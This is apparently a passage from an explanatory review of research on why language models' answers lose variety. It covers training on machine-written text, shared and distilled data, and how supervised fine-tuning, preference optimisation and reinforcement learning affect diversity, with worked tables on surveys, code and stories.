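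The loss can also build up if each generation of models learns from the last. Qiao, Du and colleagues analyse this with a bell curve in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026). In each round, a program fits a curve to a set of numbers and draws new numbers from that curve. The spread eventually shrinks to nothing if the new numbers replace the old ones, but it stabilises if they are added to the old ones. In that second case, with 200 new numbers per round, their formula puts the final variance at 99% of the original on average.

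Selection removes that protection. Qiao and colleagues prove that if each round keeps only the new numbers closest to a fixed target, the spread shrinks to nothing even though the original data remain in the pool, because the selected numbers eventually far outnumber them. Their intended example was hospitals and banks that check artificial records against their own narrow set of real ones. A web filter that favours pages resembling encyclopedias and newspapers could have a similar effect if developers applied it to each new generation of machine-written pages, but this extrapolates from a very simple model.

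### If every developer trained on everything

If every developer used the most diverse corpus available, they would train on much the same data, and their models might become more alike. Models from different developers already agree often. In *The One-Word Census* (2026), "oak" made up 95% of the answers from 105 models in one category. But *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that calling agreement excessive requires a baseline for how much models should agree.

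One baseline comes from models that fit their data perfectly. Suppose one developer has a corpus with a 60/30/10 split between a river, a thief and a weaver, and another has a corpus with a 10/30/60 split. They can train on their own corpora, or they can pool them and both train on the resulting 35/30/35 split. These are the chances that two answers match:

| | Answers from the same model | Answers from different models |
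|---|---|---|
| Separate corpora | 46% | 21% |
| Pooled corpus | 33.5% | 33.5% |

Pooling the training data makes each model less repetitive but makes the two models more alike. Someone who picks a model at random for each answer gets matching answers 33.5% of the time with or without pooling, so pooling moves variety from the differences between models into each model's own answers. If post-training then sharpens every model with an exponent of 4, pooling makes answers more varied overall, with matches 36% of the time instead of 45%. Similarity between models alone therefore isn't a good argument against broad data, especially for people who use only one assistant.

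Experiments on shared training data have measured outcomes other than the variety of generated text. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) found in *Picking on the Same Person* that when decision-making systems were trained on the same data, the same person was more likely to get the same result from each system. Those systems made predictions about people and didn't write text.

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a small collection of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a model. In each of ten rounds, the models generated new text, which the researchers shuffled and divided among the models for the next round of training. A single model predicted real Wikipedia text best at first, but it deteriorated quickly. Groups of four did best on average over the ten rounds. With a larger model, groups of 16 did best.

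This suggests that separate models can slow the decay caused by training on machine-written text. But Hodel and West didn't measure how similar the models' outputs were. They also divided the text at random, so the models were trained on different samples of the same kind of writing, whereas a medical publisher and a poetry archive would supply different kinds.

Models may also resemble each other because many developers train on text generated by a rival's model, a practice called distillation, which can pass on that model's habits. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) tested whether models could be led to contradict themselves about their own identity, and how closely their responses resembled those of other models. It found signs of heavy distillation in most well-known models, with Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao as exceptions. But shared web pages could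 also produce similar responses, so the second test can't separate the two causes. Jiang and colleagues warn that different models' answers often overlap, so learning from several models at once may not add much variety.

In Fortier and colleagues' study, all three base models, which had no post-training, most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. For time, Llama favoured a river and the other two favoured a thief. An answer from Llama and one from OLMo could therefore match at most 24% of the time, although each model repeated itself more than 70% of the time. The models' training corpora probably overlap a great deal, but this evidently doesn't force them to choose the same metaphor.

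Models trained on old books could provide a cleaner comparison. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) evaluates several whose training text ends between 1875 and 1930, so their pretraining data contain no web pages or chatbot output. It compares how well they predict text from before and after their cut-off dates. Asking their base versions for metaphors about time would show whether river metaphors still dominate without the modern web.

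## Does more varied fine-tuning data make answers more varied?

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining corpora, so developers can choose their contents more carefully. Experiments with human-written data suggest that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can make a model's answers about as varied as the human answers it learns from. But developers often fine-tune on answers written by other models, which tend to vary less. Preference optimisation after SFT can also remove variety that SFT preserved.

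### Learning from survey answers

Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small assistants, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Qwen, on three opinion surveys. Two of the surveys, the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies, cover the United States. From the third, the World Values Survey, they used data on 22 countries.

Each training example was one person's answer to one question. The prompt described the person's age, sex and education, and where and when they lived, then gave the question with lettered options. The model had to reply with a single letter, so the researchers could read its probability for each option directly. They calculated the chance that two of the model's answers would match, and compared it with how often two real people from the same demographic group agreed.

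| Model | General Social Survey, before | Election Studies, before | World Values Survey, before | All three, after training on all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 2.05 | 2.42 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.53 | 2.92 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 | 1.77 | 2.02 | 1.00–1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 0.99–1.02 |

The figures are median collision ratios, where 1 is the human level. Three of the models initially gave answers that were far too uniform. At a ratio of 2.92, a model gives about a third as many effective answers as people do. With more than roughly 3,000 training examples, the median came within 10% of the human level for every model on every survey.

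Smaller datasets could make the match worse. Qwen3.5 2B started with almost exactly the right amount of variety on the General Social Survey, but training on too few examples raised its ratio to as high as 2.22. Random errors from limited data may explain this, but confirming it would require repeating each training run many times, as the researchers did with their invented languages.

Before training, Qwen3.5 2B had a good ratio, but its answers still differed from people's. The median total variation distance between the models' answers and people's was at least 0.32 for every model and survey, so even the model with the right amount of variety typically had about a third or more of its probability on the wrong options. After training on all the data, the median distance was between 0.06 and 0.11, which shows that the models had learned which answers people give as well as how much people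 disagree.

Just 3,000 examples were enough. The General Social Survey data include 376 questions and more than 2,500 demographic groups, so 3,000 examples is about eight answers per question, mostly from people in different groups. Few prompts would repeat exactly. This suggests that a model can learn how varied its answers should be from single answers to many similar prompts.

The improvement also held for people whose answers weren't used in training, with median ratios between 1.03 and 1.08 after training on all the data. But these people had answered the same questions as everyone else, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model's answers would have the right variety on a new question, let alone on a request for a metaphor.

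### Learning from human programs

The researchers repeated the experiment with CodeNet, a collection of programming contest problems and people's solutions. They trained the same four models on Python programs that the contest's judges had accepted, then had each model write 32 programs per problem.

Whole programs almost never match exactly, so the researchers compared their structure. They converted each program into a tree of its operations, ignoring comments, layout and the choice of names. For each pair of trees, they counted the fewest insertions, deletions and relabellings needed to turn one into the other. They divided that count by the total number of nodes in both trees and subtracted the result from 1 to get the similarity. For example, two accepted solutions with 34 nodes each differed by two edits, so their similarity is 1 − 2/68, or 0.97.

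| Model | Ratio before | Ratio after | Valid Python before | Valid Python after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.04 | 0.97 | 94.8% | 91.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.64 | 0.97 | 99.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.74 | 0.92 | 43.1% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.84 | 1.00 | 13.5% | 89.7% |

The Gemma models began with too little variety and the Qwen models with too much, and all four moved closer to the human level. This is good evidence that SFT doesn't push variety in one fixed direction. (These ratios aren't comparable with the survey ones, because even quite different programs share some structure.)

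The Qwen results are harder to interpret. Before training, only 13.5% of Qwen3.5 4B's outputs were valid Python, so its starting ratio describes a small and possibly unusual part of what it wrote. The comparison also included every model program that Python could parse, even if it didn't solve the problem, while all the human programs were correct. Some of the variety in the models' programs may therefore come from their errors.

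### Learning from other models' answers

Assistants usually go through more training than this, and much of their data may come from other models. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed these effects through the stages of Olmo 3's post-training. They compared 13 versions with 7 billion parameters each, on 15 tasks ranging from mathematics to stories. Each model answered every prompt 16 times, at a temperature of 0.6 and a nucleus-sampling p of 0.95.

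Two lines of Olmo 3 went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, but with different data. The Think line learned to reason before answering, from about 2.3 million examples written by just two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line learned to answer directly, from about 2.2 million examples that drew on several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The table shows how each stage changed the average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt, as a percentage of the base model's:

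| | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left at the end | 38% | 34% |

After SFT, the Instruct line, which had the broader data, kept 62% of the base model's variety, while the other line kept only 38%. DPO then removed much more variety from the Instruct line, and the two ended up about equally repetitive. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data affect when and how sharply variety disappears, but not how much remains at the end.

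The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of broader data, because the Instruct line didn't start from the base model. Its developers took the Think model after SFT, when it had already lost 62% of its variety, and fine-tuned it again on the broader data. The second round therefore restored about two fifths of the variety that the first had removed. This fits the CodeNet result that SFT can increase variety as well as reduce it, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the base model had been fine-tuned directly on the broader data.

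The two datasets also differed in more than their number of sources. Only the Think data contained reasoning, and the Instruct data included examples of calling outside software. Karouzos and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning by making the Think models answer without it. Variety hardly changed on most tasks, so reasoning doesn't seem to be the main cause of the loss. Summaries were an exception. On Reddit posts, the finished Think model's variety score doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, but a judging model preferred its summaries to the reference ones only 12.5% of the time, down from 38%.

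Broader data also helped least on open-ended prompts, where people most notice repetition. Across four sets of these prompts (everyday instructions, stories, contested values and difficult requests from real users), Think lost an average of 60% of its variety during SFT and Instruct lost 56%. The large differences between the two came from tasks such as summarising, mathematics and predicting a program's output. On stories, Think lost 56% and Instruct lost 49%, and both lines finished with 37% of the base model's variety.

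Those stories also show why counting different words can mislead. The finished Think model used a much wider range of phrases than the base model, with a score of 0.80 against 0.23, but the embedding distance between its stories was smaller, at 0.20 against 0.54. By the Vendi score, sixteen stories from the base model were as varied as about 7 completely dissimilar ones, and sixteen from the finished model were as varied as about 2.6. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) also followed a single model through its stages of post-training and found that each stage narrowed its story continuations on every feature measured.

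### Does reinforcement learning alone avoid the problem?

A third group of Olmo 3 models skipped SFT and DPO. Their developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, and these models kept 93% of its variety on average. They also improved much less than Think and Instruct, so the result doesn't establish that reinforcement learning is harmless to variety. They answered between 50% and 61% of school mathematics problems correctly on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think.

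Their stories were as varied as the base model's, and a judging model preferred them to the base model's only about half the time. Nothing in their training rewarded good stories, so the training probably left the stories as they were. Variety sometimes fell further when the reward was narrower. On programming tasks, models rewarded for working programs kept 90% of the base model's variety, while models trained with more general rewards kept all of it.

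The Think model's answers became more varied during reinforcement learning, but by only 4 percentage points, mostly on summaries and programs. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that training without a KL penalty let the model recover answers that earlier stages had suppressed. But the same method reduced variety in the Instruct line.

### How much of the lost variety was errors?

A base model gives varied answers to a mathematics problem partly because many of them are wrong. To separate errors from useful variety, Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance on six tasks with checkable answers, both among all the answers and among only the correct ones. If training reduces the distance among all answers but not among correct ones, it has removed wrong answers without narrowing the range of correct ones.

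| Task | Share of the loss found among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable requirements (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programs that complete a given function (HumanEval) | Less than 10% |

On HumanEval, almost all the lost variety was broken code. On IFEval, where a request might specify a length or format, most of it was acceptable answers. The split for MBPP is uncertain because the scores Karouzos and colleagues report for the finished Instruct model imply about 62% rather than 38%.

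When a model's correct answers become less varied, asking it the same question many times and taking the most common reply improves accuracy less. With 16 tries, this method raised the base model's accuracy on school mathematics from 56% to 80%. It raised the finished Think model's accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, partly because that model already answered 93% of the problems correctly and partly because its attempts were so alike.

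Stories have no correct answer, so nobody can divide up their loss of variety in the same way. A judging model rated the finished assistants' stories above the base model's in about 97% of comparisons. Some of the base model's extra variety was therefore probably bad writing, but the comparison doesn't show how much.

### Why did one experiment restore variety and the other destroy it?

The two sets of results may be consistent if SFT reproduces the variety of its training answers in both. People's survey answers are by definition as varied as the target. A teacher model's answers may already be narrow, in which case the answers of a student that copies them faithfully will be narrow too. This explanation is an inference, because Karouzos and colleagues didn't measure how varied the teachers' answers were.

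It also implies that adding teachers helps only if their usual answers differ. Suppose one teacher compares time to a river 95% of the time and to a thief 5% of the time, while another does the reverse. A student trained equally on both would use each metaphor half of the time, giving two effective answers. If both teachers use the river 95% of the time, the student gives only 1.1 effective answers, and adding eight more teachers with the same split changes nothing. Karouzos and colleagues recommend using several teachers with different training, but assistants from different companies often give similar answers, so the benefit may be limited. All the teachers they name for the Instruct line come from OpenAI.

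The survey and CodeNet models had no preference optimisation after their new fine-tuning, whereas Olmo 3 went through DPO and reinforcement learning. The Instruct line lost 23 points in DPO, which suggests that even a model fine-tuned on perfectly varied human answers could lose much of that variety afterwards. Collecting more preference data wouldn't prevent this if the reward favours uniform answers.

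Finally, Skobelev and colleagues compared models with human answers, while Karouzos and colleagues compared them with the base model. A model whose answers are less varied than its base model's may have moved towards the human level of variety, away from it, or past it. Nobody has yet fine-tuned the same base model on human answers and on teacher models' answers to the same prompts, and then compared the variety of both versions' answers with that of people's, before and after preference optimisation.

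### Training on many good answers to the same prompt

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, tested whether the variety in training data can survive preference optimisation. They trained on about 421,000 human stories from a Reddit forum where one person posts a story idea, others reply with stories, and readers vote on them. There were often several stories for the same idea, and the votes showed which ones people preferred.

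They trained two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, first with SFT and then with DPO on pairs of stories with different numbers of votes. They also tried a version of DPO that gives more weight to unusual stories. To set the weights, they calculated each preferred story's average distance from the other stories written for the same idea, then rescaled these distances so that the most typical story has a weight of 0 and the average weight is 1. The model therefore learns most from stories that readers liked and that differ most from the others written for the same idea. The method needs at least three stories per idea, because two stories are always equally far from each other.

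Every model trained on this dataset, even with ordinary SFT or DPO, wrote more varied stories than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Their stories were also more varied than those GPT-4o wrote when repeatedly asked for something very different from its earlier ones. Chung and colleagues suggest this may be because the training data includes a range of stories for each idea. Giving unusual stories more weight in training increased variety further. The best model's stories were nearly as varied in meaning as the human ones, and its quality score was only slightly below that of the best assistants.

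Variety didn't fully reach the human level with SFT alone, even with far more than 3,000 training examples. Long stories are much harder to imitate than multiple-choice answers, so the success with surveys may not carry over directly to creative writing.

Five of the paper's authors also compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written them:

| Comparison | More varied | Contains the best story |
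|---|---|---|
| Weighted DPO against GPT-4o | 100% to 0% | 68% to 24% |
| Weighted DPO against ordinary DPO | 62% to 26% | 50% to 34% |

The difference from GPT-4o is hard to dispute. The difference from ordinary DPO is less certain, because the evaluators rarely agreed about which of those sets was more varied, and the difference in quality could be due to chance. The evaluators read summaries of the stories, which can't show variety in style.

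One of the story prompts was "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now." GPT-4o wrote about two new kings who doubt themselves, an heir who fears failure and a newly promoted manager with the same problem. The weighted model wrote about a president who can't bring himself to kill, a couple sheltering from a storm, a child who meets spirits while diving and a young bear prince. The weighted model's stories differ more from one another, but some have little obvious connection to the prompt. Part of the added variety may come from the model following the prompt less closely.

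The researchers also tested how many stories per idea the method needs. When they allowed no more than four, quality dropped. Either giving every story a minimum weight or choosing better stories restored the quality, and the results were still more varied than with ordinary DPO. They didn't test a dataset with only one story per idea, so the experiment can't show how much of the variety came from having several.

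Embedding distance can also miss some kinds of repetition. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports that the emotional arcs and openings of stories become more uniform even when the training method is designed to preserve diversity. A model could therefore write stories about a president, a diver and a bear that all follow the same sequence of feelings.

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) proposes extra pretraining on a wide range of creative writing before reinforcement learning, on the grounds that reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do. The Olmo 3 results are a reason for caution, since the model line with more varied outputs after SFT had lost that advantage by the end of post-training. The reward used in the final stage probably matters as much as the writing used in earlier training.

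### Teaching a model to match many distributions

If models could learn the general skill of matching a described range of answers, developers wouldn't need to collect varied answers to every possible prompt. Sorensen and colleagues propose Spectrum Tuning to teach this skill. They combined more than 40 data sources into over 90 tasks, covering people's opinions, poems in a particular form and random numbers from a known distribution.

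Each training example begins with a description of the task, followed by several answers from the same source in random order. The model predicts each answer in turn. For the first answer it has only the description, so the likelihood objective rewards it for spreading probability over all the answers that fit. For later answers it can also use the earlier ones, for instance to work out a particular person's views. A fifth of the examples omit the description so that the model also learns to work from answers alone.

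They applied this to base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and tested them on data sources that had played no part in the training. This is a harder test than the one Skobelev and colleagues set, where the survey questions were the same in training and testing. One of the new sources was the World Values Survey, in which the models had to predict a person's answers from their earlier ones:

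| Gemma 3 12B | Average penalty per answer | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.50 | 42.1% |
| Ordinary assistant | 4.10 | 40.4% |
| After Spectrum Tuning | 1.36 | 42.6% |

All three versions guessed correctly about equally often, but their penalties correspond to different typical probabilities for the actual answer: 22% for the base model, 1.7% for the ordinary assistant and 26% after Spectrum Tuning. The assistant's main problem was therefore overconfidence, which would also make its answers too uniform if it sampled from those probabilities.

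On multiple-choice tests, Spectrum Tuning gave a lower penalty than the base model in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. On free text, it beat the base model in only 4 comparisons, tied in 28 and did worse in 1. For writing, it may therefore help mostly by avoiding the effects of ordinary post-training, rather than by improving on the base model. Sorensen and colleagues also report that their models often produce more distinct valid answers than base models or ordinary assistants.

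This is the best evidence so far that varied fine-tuning data can improve a model's probabilities on unfamiliar tasks. But the training replaces the usual conversations with descriptions and lists of answers, so the resulting model isn't an ordinary chat assistant. Turning it into one might require the kind of preference optimisation that makes answers less varied.

### Would more varied raters help?

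Developers could also collect preferences from a wider range of people. Whether this would make answers more varied depends on how training handles their disagreements. If a single reward represents everyone, even a small majority can have a large effect.

Suppose that 60% of raters prefer a river metaphor to a thief metaphor, and that the reference model uses each equally often. Reward models usually assume that the difference between two rewards is the logarithm of the ratio of raters on each side, which here is log(60/40), or 0.41. Preference optimisation then multiplies the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by exp(0.41/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. The table shows the river's share at the optimum, compared with SFT on answers in the same proportions:

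| Raters who prefer the river | SFT | DPO or RLHF, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 98% | 100% |
| 52% | 52% | 52% | 69% | 99.97% |

The same disagreement among people leads to varied answers under SFT and nearly uniform ones under preference optimisation with a weak penalty. Recruiting more varied raters can help if it makes the majority smaller. At a β of 0.1, which Chung and colleagues used, the river's share of answers falls from 98% to 69% when its support among raters drops from 60% to 52%. At a β of 0.01, the same drop in support makes almost no difference.

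Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier research in which RLHF with a single reward amplified majority preferences until they almost completely dominated. Skobelev and colleagues mention methods that preserve a distribution or mixture of preferences instead of reducing them to one number. Such methods would let a model learn that some people prefer rivers and others prefer thieves, rather than that rivers are slightly better.

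*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) proposes studying this directly by mixing answers from two groups of people in chosen proportions, then training models on the mixture with SFT, DPO and the reinforcement learning method GRPO. Each DPO pair consists of the two groups' majority answers, so the DPO data leaves out disagreement within each group. If two countries were each split 55/45 on a question, each would still contribute only its majority answer.

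Raters also need different answers to choose from. If a model supplies two river metaphors, a rater who would have preferred one about a thief can only choose between the two rivers. More varied raters are likely to help most when the candidate answers are also varied and the reward preserves the raters' disagreements instead of averaging them.
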